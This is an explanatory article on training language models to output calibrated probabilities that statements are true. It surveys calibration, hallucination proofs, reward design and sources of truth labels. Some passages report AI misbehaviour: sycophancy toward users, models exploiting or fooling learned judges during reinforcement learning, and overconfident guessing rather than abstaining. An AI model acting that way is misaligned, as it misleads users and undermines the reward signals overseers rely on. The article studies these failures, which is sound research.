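# Training language models to predict how likely statements are to be true

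## What does it mean to train a model on truth instead of text or approval?

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Developers usually train one in at least two stages. The first is next-token prediction, in which the model processes a huge body of human writing and learns to give high probability to the token the author wrote next. The second is preference training, in which people rate the model's outputs, or a second model imitates their ratings, and the developers adjust the first model to produce more of what scored well.

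With a truth-prediction objective, the model receives a statement, outputs a probability that it is true, and gets a score that depends on whether it is. The most developed proposal comes from LawZero, an organisation whose scientific director is the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Researchers were trying smaller versions of the idea by 2022.

### One statement, three objectives

LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives an example in which the input is "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030" and the output is 0.05. The number only illustrates the format and does not come from a forecast.

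Suppose a similar sentence appears in a document used for next-token prediction. The model gets "On 1 January 2030 it will" and assigns probabilities to "be", "rain", "snow", "mark" and thousands of other tokens. Its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the author's next word. If the author wrote "rain" and the model gave "rain" a probability of 0.02, the loss is about 3.9. The loss does not depend on whether it rains in Montreal that day, and the document may well be fiction.

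In preference training, a user asks whether it will rain that day, and the model drafts two replies. One explains that nobody can forecast a single day so far ahead, though rain is unlikely in early January. The other cheerfully promises a snowy New Year. A rater picks one, and training makes the model more likely to write replies like it. A careful rater might well choose the first reply, but any rater has to choose years before anyone knows whether it rained.

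Under a truth-prediction objective, the model outputs a 0.05 probability of rain, and on 2 January 2030 somebody checks the weather record. The Brier score is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, counted as 1 for rain and 0 for no rain, and lower scores are better. The model therefore scores 0.0025 if the day was dry and 0.9025 if it rained. Developers cannot wait until 2030 to update a model, so they need a large supply of statements whose truth they can already establish.

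Rob Wiblin, interviewing Bengio for 80,000 Hours, said that today's models learn what a human would be likely to say and then what people would prefer to hear, while Bengio wants a model to learn what is true.

### Why the probability of a sentence is not the probability that it is true

*Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2022) explains that a language model's token probabilities express uncertainty over ways of wording a claim, so they can't be read directly as the probability that the claim is true. For example, probability is split among "It will rain", "expect showers" and "bring an umbrella", so each may get a small share even when the claim is nearly certain. Adding up the shares of every paraphrase sometimes works, but a complex claim has a vast number of paraphrases, and it is unclear where to draw the line on what counts as one.

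*From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (Richardson, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a small model, SmolLM2-135M. The model gave "airplane" a probability of 0.0055 after "A computer is not an" and about 0.00003 after "A computer is an". The first sentence is true, but its last word got a low probability because many other words would also fit, such as "elephant", "apple" or "umbrella". The ratio of about 170 to 1 does carry information. When Richardson and colleagues corrected for the number of plausible continuations, which they put at roughly 53 and 61, the probabilities became 0.58 and 0.001. But even the corrected figures estimate whether "airplane" is an acceptable continuation, which is still a fact about text.

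Even a perfect total over all paraphrases of a claim would give only the probability that a writer asserts it, and writers can be mistaken or lying. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) use the example of training data that contains the sentence "AI will never surpass humans" to separate whether someone would say X from whether X is true. They want the probability of the event rather than of somebody's description of it.

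### Calibration, and why it is not enough

The usual test of a model's probabilities for truth is calibration. Of all the statements the model gives a probability of 70%, about 70% should be true, and likewise at every other level. In symbols, Pr(true | stated probability = p) = p for every p. The test needs many statements because we can't judge much from a single forecast, since a 5% event happens one time in twenty.

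Researchers often summarize calibration with one number, the expected calibration error. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) compute it by sorting predictions from lowest to highest probability and dividing them into ten groups of equal size. They find the gap in each group between the average stated probability and the share of predictions that came true, then average the ten gaps. The details vary between papers. For multiple-choice questions, for example, Kadavath and colleagues count only the option to which the model gave the highest probability.

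Calibration has a famous weakness, which shows up with three invented weather forecasters. Over 1,000 days it rains on 200.

| Forecaster | Stated chance of rain | What happened | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 20% every day | Rain on 200 of 1,000 days | 0 |
| Ben | 80% on 200 days, 5% on 800 days | Rain on 160 of the 200 and 40 of the 800 | 0 |
| Chloe | 60% on every wet day, 40% on every dry day | Rain on all 200 of her 60% days and on none of the others | 0.40 |

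(The zeros assume that the rain falls evenly across the groups.) Anna's calibration is perfect, but her forecasts are useless because she only repeats the base rate, the overall frequency of rain, which anyone could look up in a climate table. Ben is equally well calibrated, and his forecasts help people plan their week because they are sharper. Sharpness is how far the probabilities move from the base rate towards 0 or 1. It isn't enough on its own either, since a forecaster who tosses a coin to choose between 0% and 100% is as sharp as possible.

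This happens with real models too. Lin and her co-authors trained GPT-3, a 2020 model from OpenAI, to state its confidence in its answers to arithmetic questions, and compared it with a baseline that gave every answer the same probability. On a test set of multiplication and division questions, the calibration error was 8.5 percentage points for the baseline and 19.0 for the trained model. Their squared errors, which also take sharpness into account, were nearly equal, at 15.3 for the baseline and 15.5 for the trained model. The test questions were only slightly harder than the training questions, so a constant guess was bound to look calibrated. On a second test set, of questions with several correct answers, the trained model did much better than the baseline on both measures.

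### Being right, being calibrated and being honest

Chloe shows that a forecaster can be on the correct side of 50% every time and still be uncalibrated. She is right in this sense on all 1,000 days, but anyone who took her 60% at face value would be far too unsure about rain. Anna shows that calibration does not require knowing anything about the particular day.

Honesty, in the narrow sense of reporting what one believes, is another separate property. Suppose Anna secretly has Ben's instruments. On some mornings she thinks the chance of rain is 80% but still says 20%. Her calibration over the 1,000 days stays perfect, although she never reports what she believes. An honest forecaster with a broken barometer, by contrast, reports exactly what she believes, but her beliefs are wrong.

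In *Truthful AI*, Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021) drew similar distinctions for plain statements. They called a system truthful if everything it states is true, honest if it believes everything it states, and undeluded if everything it believes is true. A system that has no beliefs and says nothing meets all three definitions, so they added that it should also be informative. They argued for truthfulness as the public standard, partly because an evaluator can check a statement against the world without first settling what it means for a neural network to believe something. They also worried that if training rewarded both honesty and stating a particular falsehood, a system could do both by coming to believe the falsehood.

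We can check whether a model's probabilities are calibrated using only a record of its forecasts and the outcomes, but checking whether they are honest requires some access to what the model internally represents. Lin and colleagues concede that a model could be calibrated by imitating a calibrated person whose beliefs it does not share, though they consider this unlikely if the model stays calibrated across diverse questions.

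Papers also differ in what they mean by "honest". Kadavath and colleagues use the word to cover truthfulness, calibration, self-knowledge and more. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) uses it in a narrower sense, in which a predictor is honest if its outputs depend on the data, the starting assumptions and the class of model, and not on the effects its answers might have. Such a predictor can still be wrong, for instance because it had too little data.

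A hallucination is a plausible but false statement that a model presents as fact. A chatbot hallucinates if it invents a rainfall figure for Montreal on 1 January 1893 and states it flatly. If it adds that it is about 5% confident, the figure is only a poor guess, and the user knows to ignore it. Lin and her co-authors argued that calibration matters partly because users otherwise cannot tell which statements to trust.

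Sycophancy is shifting an answer towards what the user appears to believe or want by more than the user's view justifies as evidence. If a user writes "I'm getting married outdoors that day, surely it will stay dry?", the model should keep its estimate of rain at 0.05, because the message contains no evidence about the weather. If the user writes that morning that it is already pouring, the model should raise its estimate, because the report is excellent evidence. LawZero traces sycophancy to developers training assistants to please.

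### Two forms of the objective

In the purer form, the model outputs only a probability. LawZero's Predictor, the core of its Scientist AI design, takes a statement and a context and estimates the probability that the statement is true in that context. The context can change the answer a great deal. For example, the probability of "it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030" should change once the context includes the forecast from the evening before. Someone else supplies the statement, and the model writes no prose that could appeal to a rater.

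Kadavath and colleagues had already used a simple version of this with ordinary language models. They showed the model a question and a proposed answer, asked whether the answer was true or false, and measured the probability of the option labelled "True", which they called P(True). This format avoids the wording problem because a single token stands for the whole claim, so its probability isn't split among paraphrases.

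It is less clear that P(True) avoids the other problem, the gap between what people say and what is true. Kadavath and his co-authors describe the question as one about accepted truth "according to humans". Bengio goes further and says that with a normal language model, one can only ask how a person would respond. A base model's P(True) may be a prediction of what a knowledgeable person would write after "the proposed answer is". This hardly matters for trivia and arithmetic, where that person is nearly always correct, but it matters much more for questions where most people are wrong or nobody knows the answer.

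In the second form, an ordinary chatbot writes an answer followed by a verbalized confidence, which is a probability expressed in words or digits as part of the text. In an example from Lin and colleagues, GPT-3 is asked for the remainder when 23 is divided by 4 and answers "3" with "Medium" confidence. "Medium" stands for 0.5 and the answer is correct, so the squared error is (1 − 0.5)², or 0.25. This format works for any system that outputs text, even if its token probabilities can't be inspected.

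"Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words" measured how often GPT-3 got each type of question right and used that rate as the target confidence for every question of that type, rather than scoring each confidence directly. The paper acknowledges that this is crude, because "10 × 10 = 100" might get a low target just because most two-digit multiplications are hard for the model. It considers a reward based on a scoring rule more principled, but supervised training was easier to run through OpenAI's interface.

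A model of the first kind can assess any statement, including a claim by another AI system, while a model of the second kind estimates how likely its own answers are to be true. In the arithmetic experiment the answers stayed fixed, so training could only change these estimates. If developers train the answers and the estimates together, the model can also improve its score by giving answers that are easier to be sure of.

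### Where the idea came from

*Truthful AI* set much of the agenda in 2021. It is mostly about standards and institutions, but it also lists technical directions, including training on curated text and reinforcement learning on human judgements of truth. Evans and colleagues noted that even when GPT-3 was prompted to answer accurately, it would repeat common misconceptions, such as the belief that breaking a mirror brings seven years of bad luck. They also named good calibration as one mark of a "broadly truthful" system.

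Owain Evans also worked on the arithmetic experiment of May 2022, which used about 10,000 training examples. The researchers knew of no earlier model that had expressed calibrated uncertainty about its own answers in natural language. Two months later, Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic published their work on P(True), with models of up to 52 billion parameters. They also trained models to predict, before seeing any proposed answer, whether they would get a question right. The target for each question was the share of correct answers among 30 samples from the model. The largest models became well calibrated on the kind of trivia they had trained on, but were often badly calibrated on other tasks.

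In all of this early work, truth prediction was an extra skill for a model that had learned everything else from human text. In 2025, Bengio's group proposed making it the model's main task. They planned first to fine-tune an existing frontier model into a guardrail that estimates the risk of harm from a request, and later to train a system from scratch on the new objective so that it would never learn to imitate people. The 2026 paper by Bengio and colleagues adds formal arguments for the accuracy and safety of such a predictor. It sets requirements for preparing the training data, but they have not yet supplied a complete algorithm that meets them.

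## Why do imitation and approval not already produce calibrated truth?

One way to test a training objective is to imagine a model that satisfies it perfectly. If that model would still state falsehoods or misreport its uncertainty, more data and computing power won't solve the problem.

### The perfect text predictor repeats popular errors

Next-token prediction already uses a good scoring rule, the negative logarithm. This rule is strictly proper, which means that forecasters expect their best score only when they report the probability they believe. A model with the best possible score would therefore give each word the probability that an author writes it in that context.

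Suppose 100 training documents contain the words "From the Moon, the Great Wall of China is", and 60 continue with "visible" and 40 with "invisible". The wall is invisible from the Moon, so 0.01 would be a sensible probability that it is visible. But a model that gives the word "visible" a probability of 0.01 has an average loss of 2.77, while one that gives it 0.60 has an average loss of 0.67. Training therefore moves the model towards 0.60. An ideal model would lower this probability in an astronomy textbook and raise it on a forum about ancient mysteries, but in both places it would be predicting what the author writes next rather than whether the wall is visible.

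*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) lists errors copied from training data among the causes of hallucination. It also notes that later training reduces some of these errors, such as common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

### Why perfect training data would not be enough

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) proves that a good text predictor would make things up even if it were trained only on true documents.

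Their theorem is about arbitrary facts, which follow from no rule, such as "Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at Salumeria for lunch last Tuesday". They assume that each training document contains at most one such claim, that all the claims in the documents are true, and that plausible false claims vastly outnumber true ones. They also assume that the documents give no clue about which unseen claims are true. The model writes without a prompt.

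Here, a model is calibrated if the claims it produces with any given probability z have an average probability of z in naturally occurring text. This definition compares the model with text rather than with the world. *Innovation* (2026), which builds on the same framework, points out that the framework has no separate notion of truth, so a model trained on Wikipedia counts as hallucinating whenever it produces a statement absent from Wikipedia.

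The proof relies on an old statistical result, the Good-Turing estimate. If 20% of the claims in a large sample appear exactly once, then about 20% of the claims in the next batch of documents will be new. A calibrated text generator must match this rate, so about 20% of its claims will be absent from its training data. The training data doesn't show which of these new claims are true, and nearly all of them are false, so about 20% of the generator's output will be hallucination.

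In the simplest version, with a probability of at least 99% over the choice of training data,

hallucination rate ≥ M − miscalibration − 300 × F/H − 7/√n,

where M is the share of claims that appear exactly once, F is the number of facts, H is the number of possible hallucinations and n is the number of training documents. Take a million documents, M = 0.20, a million falsehoods for every fact, and a perfectly calibrated model. The last two terms are 0.0003 and 0.007, so the model hallucinates in at least 19.3% of its output.

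A model can avoid hallucinating by repeating only facts from its training data. It would then make no new claims, whereas 20% of the claims in real text are new, so its miscalibration would be about 0.20 and the bound on its hallucination rate would fall to roughly zero. Kalai and Vempala therefore stress that hallucination is not inevitable, and that developers can reduce it after pretraining if they accept somewhat worse calibration of this kind. Their theorem also gives no reason to expect arithmetic errors or invented book titles. Libraries, reviewers and authors repeat real titles many times, yet models still invent titles, so there must be other causes.

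### Generating a true statement is harder than recognising one

The theorem left out prompts and the option of replying "I don't know". *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) includes both and gives a more general argument, which compares how often a model generates errors with how well it could sort statements into valid and invalid ones.

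Their sorting test is half valid statements, drawn from the same source as the training text, and half errors, drawn at random from all plausible errors. The language model serves as the classifier. If there are |E| possible errors, the classifier labels a statement valid when the language model gives it a probability above 1/|E|. For any language model trained on error-free text,

generation error rate ≥ 2 × (misclassification rate) − |V|/|E| − δ,

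where |V| is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It is the difference between how often the model's own output lies above the threshold and how often real text does.

Suppose the training documents omit the birthdays of 1,000 people. Ignoring leap years, there are 1,000 true birthday claims about them and 364,000 false ones. A model that has learned only the format of such claims gives each one a probability of 1/365,000. This is below the threshold of 1/364,000, so the classifier labels every claim invalid. It is right about all the false claims and wrong about all the true ones, so its misclassification rate is 0.5. Because no claim is above the threshold, such claims make up none of the real text and none of the model's output, so δ is 0. The inequality then gives a minimum error rate of 1 − 1,000/364,000, or 99.73%. The model's actual error rate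 is 364/365, which also rounds to 99.73%.

The bound is informative only if δ is small, and Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining normally keeps it small. If the model's output lies above the threshold more often than real text does, scaling down the probabilities of all outputs above the threshold by a common factor would reduce the training loss, so further training will shrink δ.

Including prompts and "I don't know" replies in the training data does not remove the problem. If birthdays mentioned only once make up 20% of the training examples, a pretrained model should be wrong on at least roughly 20% of birthday prompts. The exact bound subtracts some small terms and comes to about 18% with 100 million examples and δ = 0. According to Kalai and colleagues, later experiments have largely confirmed the relationship between facts that appear only once, calibration and hallucination.

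Missing information is only one source of misclassification. In the 2025 version of the argument, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK". In ten trials it answered 2 or 3. The model receives the word as chunks such as "EEP" and "SEE" rather than as letters, which makes the letters harder to count. A related model, which reasons in writing before it answers, spelled the word out and counted one D.

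"Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate" proves a theorem about models that have to produce text, so it doesn't count against training models to be calibrated about truth. If someone asks a truth predictor whether one of the 1,000 people was born on 7 March, it can answer 1/365. Over many such questions that answer is perfectly calibrated, and it asserts nothing false. A text generator with the same knowledge picks a date and states it. Similarly, when Kalai and colleagues write in the 2026 paper that well-aligned models should be poorly calibrated, they mean calibrated to the distribution of text.

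### Why guessing pays when only correct answers count

After pretraining, developers often train a model with reinforcement learning. The model produces answers, receives a numerical reward for each, and becomes more likely to produce answers like the ones that scored well. On mathematics and coding problems, the reward usually depends only on correctness, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else.

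"I don't know" therefore earns 0. A guess with probability p of being right earns p on average, so guessing scores better whenever p is above 0. On the 1,000 unknown birthdays, a model that always guesses scores about 2.7 points on average and states about 997 falsehoods, yet it outscores a model that always admits ignorance and states none.

The same reward also removes uncertainty from the token probabilities. Suppose a question has two possible answers, A with a 60% chance of being right and B with a 40% chance. A model that chose A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time would be right in 52% of cases (0.6² + 0.4²). A model that always chose A would be right in 60%. The best policy therefore puts all its probability on A, so the token probabilities no longer show that A has only a 60% chance of being right.

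A reward based only on correctness ignores any confidence the model states. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, classify this reward as weakly proper, meaning that no report of confidence scores higher than an honest one, but only because all reports score the same. They place it at the overconfident end of a range of reward schemes because it is the limit of a family of schemes that are increasingly lenient towards overconfidence. On its own, however, it gives the same reward whether the model claims 99% confidence in an answer or 1%. It therefore does not itself favour overconfidence, but it also fails to correct overconfidence that the model has picked up elsewhere.

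Public tests create the same incentive. Kalai and colleagues looked at ten influential benchmarks and found that nine graded answers only as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a plain-language article on the same argument, accepts that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations. They contribute indirectly, because developers choose data, methods and finished models partly by these scores.

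Kalai and colleagues tested how strong this pressure is by running four frontier models from late 2025 on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. They tried to reduce hallucination with a simple method in which each model answered a question twice and then judged whether its two answers agreed. The model gave its first answer if they agreed and abstained otherwise. The table shows the share of all questions that each model got right and wrong. The figures for wrong answers are approximate because they come from subtracting the paper's net score (right minus wrong) from its accuracy.

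| Model | Right, normal | Right, with check | Wrong, normal | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

The check cut GPT-5's wrong answers by about two thirds, which most users would probably welcome. But it would lower GPT-5's score by seven points on a leaderboard that ranks models by accuracy. Penalizing wrong answers would reverse the incentive to leave the check out.

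### A proper reward can still go wrong in training

Rewarding a model's stated probabilities with a proper scoring rule does not always make them calibrated. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) used such a reward and still found severe overconfidence with one popular algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO).

GRPO has the model answer the same prompt several times. It subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Answers with a positive result become more likely. The reward in these experiments was the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome, which is a strictly proper scoring rule.

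In the first experiment, 10,000 questions were divided into 20 categories, each with its own hidden rate of "yes" answers. A minimal model had to learn these rates and could predict probabilities from 0.01 to 0.99. When trained with GRPO, it predicted 0.01 for every category with a rate below one half and 0.99 for every category above it. Its expected calibration error was 0.24, compared with at most 0.005 for two other algorithms, PPO and RLOO. In the second experiment, a real language model, Qwen3-4B, predicted whether disturbing a gene would strongly affect a cell. The calibration error was 0.29 with GRPO and at most 0.04 with the alternatives. Accuracy was 67% or 68% in every case, so checking accuracy alone would not have revealed the problem.

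Dividing by the standard deviation causes the problem, as an invented example shows. Suppose the true chance of "yes" is 70% and the model's four attempts are 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. When the outcome is "yes", the four logarithmic rewards are close together, with a standard deviation of 0.15. When it is "no", the standard deviation is 0.52, because 0.9 scores very badly. Dividing by this larger number shrinks the penalty for overconfidence in exactly the cases where it is needed. Without the division, the average result is +0.05 for the correct answer of 0.7 and −0.10 for 0.9. With it, 0.7 gets −0.09 and 0.9 gets +0.44, so training favours 0.9, and the distortion grows as the model becomes more confident.

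When Bereket and Leskovec left out the division, the calibration error fell to 0.002 in the first experiment and 0.036 in the second. The fault is easy to fix, but because of it, a model's overconfidence is not good evidence against the reward used to train it unless we also know the training algorithm.

### What raters prefer, and what comparisons can teach

A model trained perfectly on human preferences gives whatever reply the rater would choose. That would be the true reply if raters could check everything and cared only about truth, but they have limited time and often have opinions of their own. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found in data on human preferences that people were more likely to prefer a reply that matched the user's views. Both people and the models that imitate their judgements sometimes chose a well-written sycophantic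 reply over a correct one. The data therefore already contained some reward for agreeing with the user.

The best-known measurement of how post-training affects calibration is a pair of plots that OpenAI published for GPT-4 in 2023, one from before reinforcement learning and one from after. Both compare the probability the model gave to each answer letter, A to D, on multiple-choice questions with how often that letter was right. The pretrained model was well calibrated, and the model after reinforcement learning was noticeably worse. Kalai and Vempala, who reprint the plots, note that the same post-training reduced hallucination. GPT-4's answers therefore became more truthful even though its calibration got worse. The plots do not show how much of the change came from human preferences and how much from other parts of the training.

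A recent experiment isolates the effect of learning from comparisons. In *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) simulated a robot arm pushing a cube past an object it should not touch. Each push could end in 12 ways. The outcome depended on friction, delay and a small position error, none of which the language model could observe. Shi and colleagues ran all 80 combinations of these factors to get the exact probability of each outcome. They first trained a small model (1.5 billion parameters) until its estimates of the chance of an accident were off by only 2.4 percentage points on new layouts.

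Next they trained it on comparisons from an honest judge, who sees how the push really ended and picks whichever of two candidate outcomes is closer. The Bradley-Terry model, a standard way to learn from such choices, gives each option a strength and assumes that an option of strength A beats one of strength B with probability A/(A + B). Here the strengths were the language model's own probabilities. After this training, the language model had moved 33 to 43 percentage points of its probability onto outcomes that none of the 80 combinations produces. In one case it put the risk of an accident at 36.7% when the true figure was 20.0%.

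For example, the cube might have three possible landing spots in a row, and land on the left half the time, on the right half the time and never in the middle. If the judge compares left with middle, left wins when the cube lands on the left, and middle wins when it lands on the right, because middle is then closer. In every pair, each spot wins half the time, so the best Bradley-Terry fit gives each spot a probability of one third. The middle gets a third even though the cube never lands there, because an outcome can win comparisons by being close to what happened.

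More comparisons would not help, because the distorted probabilities are the best possible solution to the Bradley-Terry objective. Shi and colleagues calculated that solution before training, and it put an average of 37.9 points on outcomes that never happen, close to what the trained model did. A loss function that accounts for the judge's rule put at most 1.4 points on those outcomes using the same comparisons, so the distortion came from the objective rather than from a lack of information in the comparisons.

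The experiment covers only one simulated task, and four of the 12 outcomes are physically impossible, although about 29 points of the shift remained without them. The model's first choice of outcome was still right nearly as often as before. The experiment also left out a term, normally included in chatbot training, that keeps the model close to its starting point. But a chatbot's raters rarely know the true outcome and have no fixed rule that a loss function could take into account.

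### The knowledge may already be there

The GPT-4 plots also support a more hopeful view. A pretrained model that is well calibrated on multiple-choice questions has already learned something about how likely each answer is to be true, and post-training may only hide it. Kadavath and colleagues' work on P(True), from a year earlier, also supports this view.

As with trivia, imitation probably works here because the text is nearly always right. People who write answer keys check them, but there is no answer key for the sentence about the Great Wall.

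Current models do not reliably act on whatever they know. In another part of their experiment, Kalai and colleagues told the same four models how they would grade each answer. With a penalty of 3 points for a wrong answer, 1 point for a right one and 0 for abstaining, a model should answer only if it is more than 75% sure. All four models scored below zero, so fewer than 75% of the answers they gave were right. They also scored below zero with a penalty of 9, where the threshold is 90%, so in both cases they would have scored higher by always abstaining.

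Post-training may not be the only cause of overconfidence. Tan and colleagues cite studies in which both pretrained models and models trained with reinforcement learning overstated their confidence when they had to put it into words. This is compatible with the GPT-4 plots, which used the probabilities of answer letters, not stated percentages. A model can have well-calibrated probabilities for the letters A to D and still write "95% sure" because it imitates people who sound sure. For such a model, training on truth would mostly need to connect the stated number to information the model already has, which should be easier than teaching it new facts.

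## Where would the truth labels come from?

A scoring rule compares the model's probability with a label, and labels can be wrong. Suppose the label on a statement reads "true" with probability q. If the model reports p, its expected Brier score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²,

which is lowest at p = q. Nothing in this formula depends on whether the statement is true. Training moves the model towards the probability that the label reads "true", which matches the probability of truth only to the extent that the labels are right.

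### Biased labels and noisy labels

Suppose developers ask the public whether the Great Wall is visible from the Moon, and 80% wrongly say yes. If each training example pairs the statement with one person's answer, the model does best by reporting a probability of 0.8, just as a text predictor does best by matching how often authors write "visible". The model will also pass a calibration test that uses new answers from the same public, because 80% of those answers will also be yes. The developers would need labels from a different source to notice the error.

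*Judging with Confidence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) proves a general version of this for models that judge which of two replies people prefer. Under a Brier reward, the best judge reports exactly the share of raters who prefer a given reply. A logarithmic reward has the same optimum, apart from a small adjustment near 0 and 1. This is the desired result for preferences, since there is no further fact to get right. The paper also tests this using votes from Gemini 2.5 Flash playing various personas instead of votes from people. The mean squared gap between a small model's stated probability and the share of votes was 0.107 with the best prompting method and 0.076 after training with the Brier reward.

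A report of 0.8 also does not show why the raters disagree. Li, Song and colleagues (2026) point out in *What a Calibrated Probability Hides* that it could mean four fifths of people are sure of one answer and one fifth are sure of the other, or that everybody is unsure and leans the same way. They train a model to list the beliefs behind the answers and how common each one is. That could reveal an informed minority, but the votes alone would not show that the minority is right.

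Random mistakes do less damage. Suppose careless data entry flips 10% of labels, whatever the statement. A statement with a 0.95 chance of being true then gets the label "true" with probability 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.86, so the model should report 0.86. If a statement's chance of being true is q, the best report is 0.1 + 0.8q, which always lies between 0.1 and 0.9. This is a serious loss for anyone who needs to tell 95% from 99.9%, since the reports are 0.86 and 0.90. But the statements keep the same order, and a developer who knows the flip rate can recover the original probability by computing (0.86 − 0.1)/0.8 = 0.95.

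Taking the majority of several labels reduces random mistakes but can amplify shared ones. If three people label each statement independently and each errs 10% of the time, their majority is wrong 2.8% of the time. But if 80% of the public wrongly believes that the Great Wall is visible from space, the majority of five randomly chosen people will say it is visible 94% of the time. The probability that scores best in training then rises from 0.80 to 0.94.

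### Labels from checkers, instruments and people

Answer keys are among the easiest sources to use. School mathematics problems often come with final answers, and a program can check a model's answer against them almost instantly. But a key covers only problems that somebody has already solved, and it usually gives only the final answer, which a student can get right by making two mistakes that cancel out. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to compare intermediate steps with the official solutions, so that the labels would also cover the working. The paper's "golden" labels for that mathematics benchmark therefore depend partly on another model's judgement.

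Formal proofs are a stricter source of labels. A proof assistant such as Lean is a program that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language, so a false theorem almost never gets through. The hard part is translating the statement into that language and finding a proof. If the translation is wrong, for instance because it leaves out a condition, the label applies to a different theorem. If nobody finds a proof, the statement gets no label, because a failed search does not show that it is false.

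Running code is easier but settles fewer questions. It shows what a program does with particular inputs, which is enough to label "this function returns 7 when given 3" but not "this function is correct", since a program can pass every test that was run and still fail on another input.

Measurements can also provide labels for claims about the physical world, including weather, laboratory results and prices. But they exist only where somebody has put an instrument, and instruments can fail. An instrument may also measure something slightly different from what the claim describes. For example, a rain gauge at the airport can stay dry while it rains in the centre of Montreal.

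Labels can also come from forecasting questions, which each name an event, a deadline and a rule for deciding what happened. Nobody knows the answer before the deadline, so the model cannot have copied it from human text, and popular beliefs about the outcome don't affect the label. Developers can use past events to avoid waiting for outcomes, but then they have to keep every document that reveals the outcome out of the model's data. Vague wording also causes errors. For example, if a question asks whether a "ceasefire" will hold and the two sides exchange a few shots, the correct label is unclear.

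Expert fact-checking covers much of what is left, such as history, medicine and politics. It is slow, and experts can share the errors of their field. Fact-checkers also tend to pick claims that look suspicious, so a model trained only on their archives would predict that far too many ordinary sentences are false. Some of their verdicts, such as "half true", do not fit a label of 0 or 1.

### Using another model as the judge

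A language model can also grade answers on any topic, and each judgement takes only some computing time. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) tested whether such a judge could replace the answer key in training on mathematics.

Their judge is a 26-billion-parameter model from their own company, FuturixAI. It takes a problem and a proposed solution and outputs the probability that the final answer is correct. They ask each question twice, swapping the order of the options "correct" and "incorrect", and average the two probabilities, because the order can affect the output. They then adjust the average with a formula whose two constants they fitted on 1,024 labelled answers from other models. For example, the formula turns 0.80 into about 0.71.

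Agnihotri and Kapoor used this adjusted probability as the reward for a much smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, during 100 steps of reinforcement learning. They used GRPO but left out the division by the standard deviation, which Bereket and Leskovec had found to cause overconfidence. Other runs changed only the reward. The table shows each model's accuracy on 500 test problems, which were always graded with the answer key.

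| Reward during training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No training | 72.2% |
| Coin toss | 72.8% |
| Ordinary language model of the same size as judge | 75.5% |
| FuturixAI's judge | 76.8% |
| Answer key | 76.9% |

The judge did as well as the answer key without access to it. The coin toss is an important control because earlier work found that Qwen models sometimes improve even with random rewards.

The evidence that calibration itself helps is weaker. Over 25,600 answers sampled during training, the calibration error was 0.074 for FuturixAI's judge and 0.141 for the ordinary judge, which had been adjusted in the same way. But the models trained with the two judges differed by only 1.3 points, with a 95% interval from −0.5 to 3.1. Agnihotri and Kapoor acknowledge that they cannot say which judge trains the better model. They trained with each reward once, on one small model and only on mathematics,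 and they were testing their own company's product.

The judge also did worse where labels are hardest to get. On 1,758 problems that the small model mostly failed, the judge's average probability was 0.28, but only 17% of the answers were correct. In a separate test on code, only 74% of the answers it rated above 0.9 before adjustment were correct. Agnihotri and Kapoor attribute this to the judge reading the code without running it.

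This reward depended on the small model's answers, so the model learned to solve more problems but not to say how sure it was. Developers could instead use the judge's probabilities as labels for a truth predictor. A predictor trained on those labels with the Brier score would do best by reporting the judge's average probability for similar answers. On those hard problems, it would learn to report about 0.28 when it should report 0.17.

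Optimising a model against a judge can also make the judge's errors more common. Suppose a judge has an independent 2% chance of accepting each wrong answer. If the model tries 100 different wrong answers to one question, the judge has an 87% chance of accepting at least one. Reinforcement learning then makes that answer, and others like it, more likely. The judge's error rate on answers from before training is therefore a poor estimate of its error rate on the answers the model gives afterwards.

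Agnihotri and Kapoor cite earlier studies in which learned rewards favoured longer answers and in which a single token could fool a judge. They note that the developers of DeepSeek-R1 avoided neural reward models for reasoning, partly because models learned to exploit them. They found no sign of exploitation in their own experiment. The average reward stayed 4 to 6 percentage points below the true accuracy, although 100 steps is a fairly short test.

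A chatbot that writes both an answer and a confidence can learn to give answers that the judge overrates. A model that only outputs probabilities for statements supplied by others has less opportunity to exploit the judge in this way, because it does not choose the statements.

### When nobody can check the answer

People can train a model on statements they can check and hope that it also gives true answers about statements they can't check. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explains why this might fail. The title refers to the problem of getting a model to report information that it uses internally but does not reveal in its normal output.

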